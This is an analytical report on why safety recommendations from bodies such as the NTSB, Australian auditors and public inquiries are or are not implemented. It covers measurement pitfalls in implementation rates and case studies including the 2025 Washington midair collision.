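# What predicts whether AI safety recommendations are implemented

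## What counts as implementing a recommendation

A safety recommendation is a proposal for preventing harm that its recipient, the addressee, is free to decline. Accident investigators, public inquiries, parliamentary committees, expert commissions and auditors issue them, usually after something has gone wrong. In recent years, outside reviewers have begun sending them to AI companies. The UK government guidance *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018) gives the international definition that accident investigators use. Under this definition, an investigating authority bases the proposal on its findings, makes it to prevent accidents, and must not use it to suggest blame or liability.

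Few of these bodies can enforce what they propose. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, tells addressees in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." In Britain, public inquiry recommendations are deliberately non-binding. The legal scholar Emma Ireton (2025) explains in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations* that decisions should stay with elected officials, who also have to weigh money, politics and practicality. Refusing a recommendation can therefore be right, and a body whose recommendations are implemented more often does not necessarily give better advice.

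### Recommendations, orders and promises

An order, such as a US president's executive order to federal agencies, comes from someone with authority over the recipient, who has no right to decline it. A voluntary promise comes from the party that will have to act, as when an AI company pledges to test its models before release.

People sometimes fail to carry out recommendations, binding orders and their own promises, so comparing the three can help explain why recommendations fail. Lack of legal force cannot be the only reason if agencies also miss the deadlines in binding orders, and neither can disagreement with the advice if companies break promises they worded themselves.

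Some recommendations carry a duty to respond, which is a legal or agreed obligation to answer but not to comply. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* requires the Secretary to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, stating whether the Secretary intends to adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the limit to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires regular written updates on every open one. In Britain, by contrast, Ireton notes that the Inquiries Act 2005 does not oblige the government even to acknowledge a public inquiry's findings, although by convention it replies within about six months.

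Most recommendations about advanced AI systems are only a few years old, whereas the NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. Many of the AI recommendations have not yet received a response, and some of the laws that resulted from them have only recently taken effect. The evidence therefore has to come largely from older fields. It transfers imperfectly because an accident investigator can point to a wreck and its cause, while many AI proposals concern harms that have not happened yet.

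### From acceptance to effect

Acceptance is the addressee's statement that it agrees and intends to act. In Australia, an agreed response that reaches Parliament counts as a formal commitment. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) guide *Implementation of Recommendations* treats the reply "noted" as equivalent to disagreement, because it doesn't commit the agency to anything. Between April and August 2024, Australian ministers cleared a backlog of old parliamentary committee reports largely with a standard reply. ANAO auditors found that ministers had used it to "note" 2,464 recommendations, explaining that too much time had passed for a substantive answer.

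An agency can agree to a recommendation without implementing it. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) recommended that the Department of Defence adopt a consistent approach to adding troubled projects to its Projects of Concern list and removing them, and that it publish the policy. Defence agreed, but a follow-up audit found no clear criteria, and Defence told the auditors that hard criteria would be "absurd". The same audit covered three committee recommendations that Defence regarded as implemented because the government had replied to them. ANAO considered that each clearly required more than a reply.

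Implementation means that the addressee has carried out the recommended action or an equivalent one. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* distinguishes this from acceptance. The NTSB labels a recommendation "Open—Acceptable Response" when the addressee has a satisfactory plan, and "Closed—Acceptable Action" only when the addressee has completed the action. It uses a separate label when the addressee meets the same objective in another way. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, also leaves a recommendation open while the addressee has only a plan, and expects a written timetable with the plan.

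Much of the disagreement about scores arises over partial implementation, when an agency has gone beyond planning but has not finished. ANAO auditors judge action against the intent of the recommendation. They grade it "partly implemented" if it fell well short of that intent or if the agency had only started processes, and "largely implemented" if it fell short, but not well short, or if the agency had acted without finishing. Two careful auditors could disagree about where "short" becomes "well short", and a published implementation rate depends on whether "largely implemented" counts as implemented.

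Recipients can also stop following a recommendation after they have implemented it. The CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* page describes periodic surveys that check whether recipients still follow major closed recommendations.

A recommendation can be implemented without improving safety. For example, a railway can fit the recommended alarm and go on having accidents because drivers switch it off. Some Australian inquiries have led to the appointment of independent implementation monitors. According to Ireton, these monitors visit sites and assess whether the intended outcomes are being achieved. Most counts of implemented recommendations do not assess outcomes, so a high implementation rate is good evidence that addressees acted but only indirect evidence that anyone is safer.

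### Four suspected predictors and a rival

Four features of a recommendation or its setting come up repeatedly in advice on getting recommendations adopted: specificity, a named addressee with the power to act, follow-up tracking and political salience. The main rival explanation is the size of the ask, which is how much cost, new law or loss of freedom the recommendation would impose on its addressee. Readers can use a rough scale to rate the recommendations in a real document on all five.

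| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Vague action ("consider", "strengthen") | Exact action, but no deadline or no stated evidence of completion | Exact action, deadline and evidence |
| Named addressee | Nobody, or "the Government" | A named body that needs someone else's money or permission | A named body that can act on its own authority |
| Follow-up tracking | No regular public record | Regular public record, from addressees' own reports | Regular public record with independent checks |
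| Political salience | Little attention when the addressee decides | Occasional or specialist attention | Sustained national attention |
| Size of the ask | Fits existing budgets and powers | Needs new money, staff or rules | Needs new legislation, or a lasting loss of revenue or freedom |

Specificity is how exactly a recommendation states the action, the deadline and the evidence that would show completion. The Projects of Concern recommendation scores 1 because it described an action and a visible product, the published policy, but set no deadline.

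Professional advice is unanimous that a recommendation should specify who should act. Ireton advises inquiries to avoid phrases such as "the Government should consider", and a working paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, advises investigators to name the first entity that they expect to act. The evidence for this advice is limited. ANAO auditors found that Australia's pesticides regulator had implemented the recommendations for which responsibility was more clearly assigned, and they took this to show that clear responsibility helps implementation. But the National Indigenous Australians Agency assigned responsibility for all 11 of the audit recommendations that ANAO later examined, and fully implemented only four. Both cases concern who inside an agency is responsible for a task, which is closely related to whom a recommendation names but not the same.

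Follow-up tracking means regularly checking what became of each recommendation and publishing the results. Ireton distinguishes oversight, which collects progress reports from those responsible, from scrutiny, which verifies them independently. The British government's new central record of inquiry recommendations scores 1 because it relies on self-reported data. Some tracking checks only whether institutions responded. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* page, the inquiry asks institutions to publish a plan and timetable within six months and writes to those that have not.

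Political salience is the attention that the public and politicians are paying to an issue at a given time. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that traces the decision to hold an inquiry to victims people can identify with, visible failings and conduct that looks blameworthy. These features help to explain why an inquiry begins, but attention may have moved on by the time it reports. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* put the average length of recently completed statutory inquiries at nearly five years. Researchers should therefore score salience for the moment when the addressee decides, using something countable such as news stories or parliamentary questions. They should do this without knowing the outcome, because it is easy to remember a successful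 recommendation as a famous one.

The size of a request is hard to separate from its other features. A small request is easier to word exactly, and one body can usually carry it out alone. If specific recommendations do well, part of the reason may be that they are small. Advisers also choose how much to ask for, so they can raise their success rate by making smaller requests, without becoming more persuasive. A post on an LSE blog reports that only two of 417 committee recommendations to government called for large action, and suggests that committees ask for little because governments are more likely to accept modest requests.

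### Three ways a rate can mislead

An implementation rate is the number of recommendations implemented, divided by a stated total at a stated date. The choice of total can greatly change the rate. For 2025, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page lists 131 recommendations issued, 67 closed as acceptable and 9 closed as unacceptable. Dividing 67 by 131 gives 51%, while dividing it by the 76 closures gives 88%. Neither figure is the success rate of the 2025 recommendations, because those closed during the year may have been issued in any earlier year. The higher figure also leaves out all open recommendations, including stalled ones the board has not yet closed. Other counts include only accepted recommendations, so they leave out those that were refused.

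Self-reports can also overstate implementation. In a survey, Australian agencies told the ANAO that they had implemented 80% of its 2021–22 performance audit recommendations within 24 months. In earlier audits, the ANAO had checked 72 recommendations that agencies had reported as implemented. It found 42 fully implemented, 11 largely, 14 partly and five not at all, so about a quarter were only partly implemented or not implemented. If the same were true of the recommendations reported as implemented in the survey, the 80% would fall to roughly 59%.

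The National Indigenous Australians Agency reported that it had fully implemented all 11 of its audit recommendations, but auditors found that it had fully implemented four, largely implemented one and partly implemented six. One of the agency's closure reports had no supporting evidence, and its audit committee saw only one of the 11 reports before noting that all the recommendations were closed. The agency claimed to have fully implemented only two of ten parliamentary committee recommendations, and the auditors agreed. It had regularly monitored and formally closed the audit recommendations, but had done neither consistently for the committee ones. The overstatement therefore appeared in the set that was tracked more closely, which fits Ireton's warning that tracking based on self-reports can hide failures.

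The hardest error to avoid is crediting a recommendation with a change that would have happened anyway. Goodwin and colleagues observe that, because inquiries take so long, other people have often dealt with many of the issues before the report appears. The NTSB guards against one form of this error by classifying a recommendation as "Closed—Reconsidered", separately from its successes, if the addressee was already complying when the recommendation arrived. A change that the addressee had planned but not yet made would still count as a success.

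Consultation can improve recommendations, but it also makes it harder to tell whether they changed what an agency did. ANAO auditors show agencies their proposed recommendations before finishing a report, and in 2020–21 agencies agreed to 152 of 165. Some of that agreement must reflect better drafting, but some may reflect proposals trimmed to what the agency was going to do anyway. To separate the two, researchers need an agency plan dated before the report or a similar organisation that never received the recommendation, and they seldom have either.

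### An invented example

A comparison between two bodies can reverse once we account for how much their recommendations require. Suppose Body A and Body B each issue 100 recommendations, which a reader can sort into easy and hard.

| | Easy: issued | Easy: adopted | Hard: issued | Hard: adopted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 6 (30%) | 78% |
| Body B | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 32 (40%) | 51% |

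Body B does better with easy recommendations and better with hard ones, yet finishes 27 points behind. Each overall rate is an average of the two class rates, weighted by how many recommendations of each class the body issued:

overall rate = (share easy × easy rate) + (share hard × hard rate)

Body A's overall implementation rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, and Body B's is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%. If half of each body's recommendations were easy and half were hard, A's rate would fall to 60% and B's would rise to 67.5%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It is also a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the recommendations counted, or the bodies compared, differed from the start.

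Suppose Body A publishes a tracker and Body B does not. Someone who saw only the totals might attribute the 27-point gap to the tracker, when all of it comes from what each body chose to recommend. Comparing easy recommendations with easy ones and hard with hard avoids this mistake, but only if they are graded honestly. A grader who knows which recommendations were implemented will be tempted to call those the easy ones. Having two people grade the texts separately, before either looks up the outcomes, reduces this risk.

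## The US National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB names a recipient for every recommendation, grades the replies and keeps the correspondence in a public database. Two of the four suspected predictors, a named addressee and follow-up tracking, therefore vary little among its recommendations, so they usually don't explain why some are implemented and others aren't. The board's files are a good place to look for other reasons because some recommendations come in pairs that differ mainly in how much the board asked for.

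### From letter to closed file

The board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They vote on every accident report and recommendation before publication, according to *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The board then writes to whoever it thinks is best able to act. For example, it addressed one letter (NTSB, 2026) to Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA regulates US civil aviation and runs air traffic control, and it receives most of the board's aviation recommendations.

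Each recommendation starts with the status "Open—Await Response". When a reply arrives, staff analyse it and propose a grade, which the members approve. Under the NTSB definitions, a reply is unacceptable if the addressee disputes the need for action, offers an alternative that the board finds inadequate, or moves too slowly. The board can leave such a recommendation open and keep trying to persuade the addressee. It closes the recommendation as unacceptable when it has no more evidence to offer and believes that further letters would not change the addressee's position. Sometimes an addressee convinces the board that the proposed action would not work or would cause new problems, and the board closes the recommendation as "reconsidered".

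The NTSB's internal guidance, as described by GAO, allows three to five years for most recommendations and six to ten for non-urgent ones that need legislation, regulation or similar action. About 1,200 recommendations are open at any time. According to the NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, staff analysed 114 replies that year and sent 16 reminders to addressees that had not answered.

On the scale in the previous section, a typical board recommendation scores 1 for specificity, since it describes an exact action but sets no deadline. It scores between 1 and 2 for tracking, because the board judges progress itself but relies largely on what the addressee tells it.

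### An acceptance rate of about 82%

The acceptance rate on the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* page rose only from 80.5% in 1988 to 82.2% in 2008, and stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% throughout. The page does not define the rate, but its steadiness suggests that it is cumulative, covering recommendations since 1967, because a rate based on a single year's closures would vary more. In 2024, the board closed 79 recommendations as acceptable and 20 as unacceptable, which is an acceptance rate of 80%. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 88%. If the old series is cumulative, it is a poor guide to whether the board did better in one decade than in another, since thousands of old cases would outweigh the new ones.

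The NTSB's current statistics page lists closures for the latest year but no long-run rate. The nearest current equivalent is the combined rate for 2024 and 2025, when 146 of 175 closures (83%) were acceptable. Discussions of the board also cite another 82% figure, which GAO took from the board's 2018 annual report. That figure is the share of all recommendations that the board had closed, whether or not the recipient had done what the board wanted.

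In 2024, the board closed 28 recommendations to the US Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptable share of 70%. For all other recipients, including companies, states and trade associations, it closed 51 as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable, or 86%. A manufacturer can often satisfy the board by rewriting a manual, whereas a federal regulator may have to write a rule that imposes costs on a whole industry. We would expect this gap if larger changes are less likely to be made, but a single year's closures are not enough to rule out other differences between the two groups.

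Closure rates can also make an agency look more responsive than it is if it leaves difficult recommendations open. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, had three recommendations closed as acceptable in 2024 and none as unacceptable, a rate of 100%. But another 65 recommendations to the agency were open with unacceptable replies at the end of the year.

### Aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019

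*Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) tracks what happened to all 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. Roggow chose those years because the board had finished all its investigations from the period. The FAA received 131 of the recommendations and manufacturers received 19. The rest went to trade associations, other government agencies, foreign regulators, aircraft operators, or several recipients at once.

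| Status on 31 January 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable | 80 |
| Closed, unacceptable | 29 |
| Closed, reconsidered or no longer applicable | 9 |
| Open, acceptable reply | 55 |
| Open, unacceptable reply | 14 |
| **Total** | **187** |

The 80 acceptable closures include 11 in which the addressee met the objective in another way and one in which it did more than the board had asked. The 80 closures make up 43% of the 187 recommendations issued and 68% of the 118 closed, a real example of the denominator problem described in the previous section. Excluding the nine closed recommendations that the board reconsidered or that no longer applied raises the second figure to 73%.

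All three figures are correct, but 43% is the best measure of the share of recommendations that addressees had carried out after five to ten years. That share will rise, and it will reach 72% of those issued if addressees complete all 55 of the open recommendations that have acceptable replies. Some of that increase has already happened. In February 2026 the FAA adopted a 2018 recommendation on cockpit voice recorders, too late to be included in Roggow's count.

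Roggow's closure times understate how long the process takes because they cover only closed recommendations. The fastest 39 took up to 958 days, the next 40 up to 1,766 days (4.8 years), and the last 39 up to 2,836 days (7.8 years). Every recommendation still open in January 2025 was more than five years old. The board therefore closed only 79 of the 187 recommendations (42%) within 4.8 years, and some of those closures recorded refusals.

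Roggow also sorted the recommendations by theme. The most common theme was company, management, staffing or regulatory issues, which appeared in 57% of them. It appeared in 18 of the 29 unacceptable closures and 37 of the 80 acceptable ones, so 67% of closed recommendations with this theme ended acceptably, compared with 80% of those without it. Roggow ran no significance tests and presented such differences only as observations. A chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.14, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven if the theme made no difference.

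The themes also do not correspond closely to cost. Closed recommendations about training ended acceptably only 62% of the time (16 of 26), compared with 77% for the others, even though training sounds cheaper than regulation. Recommendations could have several themes, and Roggow coded them all without a second coder to check the results. The categories are also too broad to measure how much each recommendation required, since "training" could mean a leaflet or an annual course for every air traffic controller. Roggow suggests that future researchers examine whether excessive costs or institutional conflicts of interest explain the refusals.

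The tone of the letters is little help in predicting success. Roggow analyzed the correspondence with software, checked the results, and found about twice as much very negative language in letters about unacceptable outcomes. Refusals probably cause frustration, so this doesn't show that harsh letters cause refusals, but it suggests that harsh letters often failed to reverse them.

### Quick bans and slow rules

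The FAA acted quickly on both urgent recommendations in Roggow's set. In 2018 a sightseeing helicopter lost power and crashed into New York's East River, and its five passengers drowned. That year the board urgently recommended that the FAA ban commercial flights with open doors if passengers wore harnesses they could not quickly release, and the FAA issued the ban three days later. The other urgent recommendation concerned potentially unsafe wiring in one series of Piper aeroplanes, and the FAA issued the recommended order within weeks.

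Both requests were narrow, and the FAA could meet them with powers it already had. Three days is so fast that the FAA may have been preparing the harness ban before the recommendation arrived.

The board waited much longer for a rule on safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks before they cause accidents. In 2016 it asked the FAA to require them of all charter and commuter operators. It repeated the request in its reports on seven fatal accidents, which together killed 39 people, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. The FAA issued the rule in April 2024, and the board closed the recommendation that August. Operators had three years to comply, so the board closed it after the systems became a legal requirement but before every company had adopted one.

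In two companion recommendations from 2016, the board asked the FAA to require the same operators to install flight data recording devices and set up programmes to monitor the data. The board had already repeated both requests several times, and both were still open with unacceptable replies when Roggow collected the data. The board sent them to the same agency and tracked them in the same way as the recommendation that succeeded, so persistence alone cannot explain the difference. The need to buy equipment may have made them harder to accept, although a safety management system also costs money.

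Cockpit voice recorders provide a cleaner test of whether the size of a request matters. In 2018 the board asked the FAA to require recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two, because two-hour recorders often erased important evidence before investigators could retrieve it. One recommendation covered newly built aircraft and another covered existing ones. The reasoning, addressee and technology were the same, but the second would require owners to replace working equipment. The FAA's rule of February 2026 covers only new aircraft. The board is still asking for a retrofit requirement, which the FAA earlier estimated could affect about 13,500 aircraft. Even the easier request took more than seven years, and by then European and international aviation bodies had adopted similar standards.

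The same request can fare differently with different recipients, so size is not the whole explanation. In 2016 the board asked the FAA and three contractors that provide air traffic control to use recent midair collisions as examples in controller training, and to brief supervisors and controllers on the mistakes involved. The contractors satisfied the board on both recommendations, but the FAA did not. All four organisations received the same two recommendations about the same accidents, so wording, tracking and public attention cannot explain the difference. The FAA may have had a bigger task, because it has a much larger workforce to train, and it may also have been less willing. Two recommendations are too few to separate these explanations.

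Recommendations that receive great public attention can also take many years to implement. In November 2001 an American Airlines jet crashed in New York after its pilot moved the rudder sharply back and forth, killing 265 people. In 2004 the board asked the FAA to change its design standards so that airliners would handle such movements safely. The FAA published the final rule in November 2022.

### The Most Wanted List and repeated requests

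From 1990 to 2023 the board tried to draw political attention to safety problems with its Most Wanted List, a regularly updated selection of those it wanted others to fix. According to GAO, the list was meant to make industry, Congress and the public more aware of these problems and to encourage action on open recommendations. The 2019–2020 edition had ten issues, covering 268 recommendations. Staff chose titles they hoped would attract the media.

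A high success rate among the listed recommendations would not prove that the publicity worked, because the board selected issues partly for their chances. For the 2019–2020 list, senior staff scored 15 proposed issues from 1 to 5 on four criteria and combined the scores:

total = (4 × potential risk) + (2 × external support) + (2 × likelihood of success) + number of open recommendations

The last term was also a score from 1 to 5, so the maximum total was 45. Staff planned to forward issues that scored at least 30. Crash-resistant helicopter fuel systems scored 22, with 2 for risk, 3 for support, 2 for likelihood of success and 4 for open recommendations. A board member later suggested adding the issue anyway, citing an investigation of a high-profile crash. The board included it under a broader heading. So attention can lead to a problem being listed, as well as result from the listing.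 Two members wanted to leave out speeding, partly because they doubted the country wanted to tackle it.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because every issue on the list needed at least one open recommendation, so requests that addressees had already met could not qualify. To measure the list's effect, researchers would have to compare listed recommendations with unlisted ones that were equally old, demanding and well supported when the board made its choice.

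The list did not always match the board's recommendations. It included loss of control in small aircraft in 2015, 2016 and 2017–2018, but Roggow found that none of the 187 recommendations cited the problem. When the board publicizes a problem without a matching recommendation, addressees have nothing specific to accept or refuse. Since retiring the list, the board has highlighted a few successful recommendations each month.

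Repeated recommendations look less successful for a similar reason. The board repeats requests that addressees have already resisted, so these may succeed less often even if repetition helps. Only 15 of Roggow's 187 recommendations were repeats, and five of those had been repeated at least twice. Four of the five concerned regulatory activities, compared with 22% of the recommendations that the board had not repeated, so these five were probably harder requests from the start. The seven repetitions before the safety management rule may have worn down resistance, or the FAA may have become ready to act for other reasons.

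### After the 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. After an earlier near miss, a working group on helicopter traffic had recommended moving or removing Route 4, a helicopter route close to the airport. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

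Six weeks after the crash, the board issued two urgent recommendations. It asked the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever aeroplanes were using certain runways, and to provide another route for helicopters. The FAA closed that stretch, and in January 2026 it published an interim rule restricting traffic. The FAA had refused nearly the same request before the crash, so its agreement afterwards is good evidence that circumstances outside a recommendation affect whether it is implemented. Public attention may not fully explain the change, because the crash also proved how dangerous the route was. The FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* also dates its first restrictions on helicopters near the airport to January 2025, before the board had issued any recommendations.

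The board finished its investigation in January 2026. It found that the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations had helped cause the collision, and it issued 50 new ones. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* page lists 33 to the FAA, eight to the Army and nine to four other bodies. The recommendations range from annual checks of helicopter route charts to new collision-warning equipment for whole classes of aircraft.

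The FAA's replies appeared on 18 May 2026, the last day of the 90-day response period. An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that the agency had fully addressed seven recommendations and planned to fully address more than half by the end of 2027. In many of its written replies, the FAA said only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" a proposal. The Army agreed with seven of the eight recommendations it received, or at least with their intent.

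In September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, Reuters). The board can accept a reply that contains only a satisfactory plan, so the other 22 replies do not necessarily represent implemented recommendations. It is too early to calculate a meaningful implementation rate for the 50 recommendations, given how long the board allows for rulemaking.

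The most prominent dispute is about ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft and can warn them of a collision. It receives the position signals that other aircraft send with ADS-B Out, which the FAA already requires in busy airspace. The board has called for an ADS-B In requirement since 2008. After a 2019 collision between two sightseeing aircraft in Alaska, it recommended both systems for charter and commuter flights. The FAA at first preferred voluntary adoption, partly because a rule could take several years. It later replied that its existing requirements were adequate, and repeated this in 2024.

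The Washington crash put far more pressure on the FAA. Board chair Jennifer Homendy said ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. In May 2026 the FAA said it would begin writing rules on equipment, but that legislation might determine the timing or approach. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Reuters in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer lawmakers' direction. By September the board still found no clear commitment to require ADS-B In.

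The contrast with Route 4 is informative because both recommendations followed the same crash and went to the same agency. Closing a stretch of helicopter route took weeks and required no one to buy equipment, while an ADS-B In requirement would impose costs on aircraft owners across the country. Bedford's answer also suggests that a lack of legal authority did not hold the FAA back.

Public attention had more effect in Congress. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which included an ADS-B In requirement. In the House of Representatives, the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure. The NTSB (2026) told House committees that their rival bill, the ALERT Act, would leave many of the board's recommendations unimplemented, including the one on ADS-B In. The House passed a broad aviation safety bill in April 2026 by 396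 votes to 10, but the two chambers remained divided through the summer.

On 7 December 2026 negotiators announced a final agreement on the ROTOR Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the bill would require ADS-B In, narrow the military's exemption from transmitting aircraft positions and order safety reviews at airports across the country. Congress was ready to vote on it but had not yet passed it. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) gives 2031 as the date for the ADS-B In mandate, 23 years after the board first asked for one.

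## Public inquiries in Australia and Britain

The NTSB could keep asking for ADS-B In for 18 years because it is a permanent agency, but a public inquiry closes after delivering its report. Ministers set one up to investigate a disaster or scandal, often with a judge in charge. The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee complained in 2024 that inquiries cannot pursue the government because "the moment they report, they cease to exist", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations*.

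Stark and Yates point out in *Public Inquiries and Policy Design* that an inquiry is temporary and so doesn't have to worry about its own survival, which helps to make it independent. Being temporary becomes a weakness after the inquiry publishes its report. Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 doesn't require a reply, so a minister can ignore the report, and the inquiry no longer exists to object.

Some inquiries name the body that should act, while others address governments in general, and only a few have had anyone check progress afterwards. The NTSB's recommendations do not vary in these ways, so inquiries offer a better chance to see whether naming a body and tracking progress affect implementation.

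### What became of 288 Australian recommendations

In 2013 an Australian royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of inquiry, began investigating how institutions had responded to child sexual abuse. It hired researchers to check what governments had done with 288 recommendations from 67 inquiries held over the previous two decades. The Parenting Research Centre's *Implementation of recommendations arising from previous inquiries* (2015) gives the results.

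The royal commission used its legal powers to make the federal, state and territory governments report whether they had implemented each recommendation and provide documents as evidence. The researchers compared these documents with the wording of the recommendations. More than 70 recommendations concerned legislation, and two people with legal qualifications checked those against the law.

| Type of recommendation | Number | In full | In part | Not implemented | Undetermined |
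|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 62 | 52% | 13% | 21% | 15% |
| Policy | 103 | 50% | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| Practice | 58 | 50% | 14% | 24% | 12% |
| Legislation | 70 | 39% | 21% | 27% | 13% |
| **All** | **288** | **48%** | **16%** | **21%** | **14%** |

A few recommendations appear under more than one type. The undetermined group contains 41 recommendations for which governments supplied too little evidence, so the share implemented in full could be anywhere from 48% to 63%. Governments were still working on or considering 24 of the 61 recommendations that the researchers rated as not implemented.

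Governments fully implemented recommendations about legislation less often than the others, as we would expect if larger requests fare worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in eleven. The gap also nearly disappears if partial implementation counts, since 60% of recommendations about legislation were implemented at least in part, compared with 64% to 67% of the other types. Governments therefore more often implemented recommendations about legislation only in part.

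Cost alone does not explain why governments implemented recommendations on some subjects more often than others. They fully implemented 18 of 27 recommendations on screening people who work with children, but failed to implement 10 of 17 on child protection training. Roggow found that aviation recommendations about training also did worse than their apparent cost would suggest.

Some of the differences in implementation rates between governments probably reflect record-keeping. Western Australia had fully implemented 71% of its recommendations and Tasmania 29%, but the researchers could not find out what happened to nine of Tasmania's 28. Recommendations from older inquiries were more likely to have been implemented, mainly because governments had more time to act. In a few old cases, officials could no longer find records of what their predecessors had decided.

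The royal commission picked the 288 recommendations because they were relevant to its work, and did not include the complete list from any inquiry. The 48% is therefore not an estimate for Australian inquiries in general.

Governments' stated reasons for inaction included disagreement with the policy, lack of money, the arrival of newer reforms and recommendations that went beyond their powers. A 2005 report on people who had grown up in institutions recommended that the federal government find a way to make churches and charities open their files, and consider a royal commission if the institutions did not cooperate. The government set up a royal commission about eight years later. It told the commission that it had found no way to compel the churches and charities, so naming the government as the body that should act had achieved little.

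### Precise about the result, flexible about the method

The researchers also surveyed 44 public servants who had overseen the implementation of inquiry recommendations. Among the factors that help, 90% gave high ratings to each of having someone champion the change, a project team, and public or government support, and 78% gave high ratings to regular progress reports. Among the obstacles, 85% gave high ratings to tight budgets, 85% to staff shortages or existing workloads, and 70% to features of the recommendation itself.

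These answers are weak evidence that resources matter more than wording. Officials may find it easier to blame a budget than their own department's reluctance, and the difference of 15 percentage points is about seven of the 44 people surveyed. The survey also asked about recommendations in general, so nobody can match the answers to what happened to the 288.

Interviews with 43 people who had run inquiries, implemented their recommendations or reviewed progress revealed disagreement about how specific recommendations should be. One implementer advised, "keep it short, keep it precise and don't give them any wriggle room". Many interviewees wanted each recommendation to state its purpose, the responsible body, the action and the deadline. They warned against words such as "consider" and "review", which let governments exaggerate what they have done.

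Other interviewees wanted more flexible recommendations because they thought prescriptive ones encouraged governments to tick off actions and lose sight of the purpose. Several surveyed officials agreed, complaining that narrow recommendations addressed immediate failings but not their causes. But governments had also told the royal commission that some recommendations were so broad that it was unclear which policy would satisfy them.

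Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different parts of a recommendation. An inquiry can specify who should act, what result they should achieve and by when, while leaving them to choose the method. Methods can go out of date. A 2002 review asked South Australia to consider a card-based screening system, and the state later replied that internet databases had replaced such cards. A recommendation to ensure reliable checks on people working with children would have stayed relevant for longer. Anyone scoring specificity should therefore accept an exact result in place of an exact method.

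The researchers did not score the 288 recommendations for specificity, so the study does not show that specific ones succeed more often. Detailed recommendations can look less successful because of how researchers rate them. In 2003, for example, a committee asked the Australian Capital Territory's government to simplify the reporting of child abuse, create a procedure for dealing with professionals who failed to report it, and review the penalty for failing to report. The government did two of the three, and the researchers rated the recommendation as partially implemented. If the committee had made three separate recommendations, the researchers would have counted two successes and one failure.

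### Royal commissions since 2000

Stark, Punter and Zarrabi tracked 444 recommendations from six Australian federal inquiries and interviewed people who knew the policy areas. They concluded that governments had not implemented the recommendations extensively. Knowt's *Royal Commissions in Australia*, a set of unofficial study notes on their article, gives results for each inquiry, and its counts add up to the article's total of 444.

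| Subject of inquiry | Recommendations | Implemented at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat exports under the UN Oil-for-Food Programme | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Equine influenza | 38 | 38 (100%) |
| Collapse of the insurer HIH | 61 | 36 (59%) |
| Building and construction industry | 212 | 80 (38%) |
| Trade union governance and corruption | 79 | 30 (38%) |
| Home insulation programme | 49 | 12 (24%) |
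| **Total** | **444** | **201 (45%)** |

Only 166 recommendations, or 37%, were implemented in full. The construction inquiry produced almost half of all recommendations and lowered the overall rate. If each inquiry counted equally, the average rate would be 60% instead of 45%.

The equine influenza inquiry is the clearest success, because interviewees said that its recommendations had improved Australia's defences against animal disease. The recommendations were narrow and practical, on matters such as quarantine for imported horses. The government also asked an independent expert, Peter Shergold, to check progress, and he delivered five reports between 2008 and 2010. The inquiry had both modest recommendations and independent tracking, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

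The federal government passed 29 of the insurance inquiry's 61 recommendations to other bodies. Australia's financial regulator, APRA, carried out most of those it received, but those for state governments, the stock exchange and the bodies that set accounting standards were not carried out. The federal government still described many of the 29 as implemented. A likely reason for the difference between recipients is that APRA already wanted similar changes, while the others had no obligation to make them. Public attention is unlikely to explain the difference, because all 29 recommendations came from the same inquiry after the same corporate collapse.

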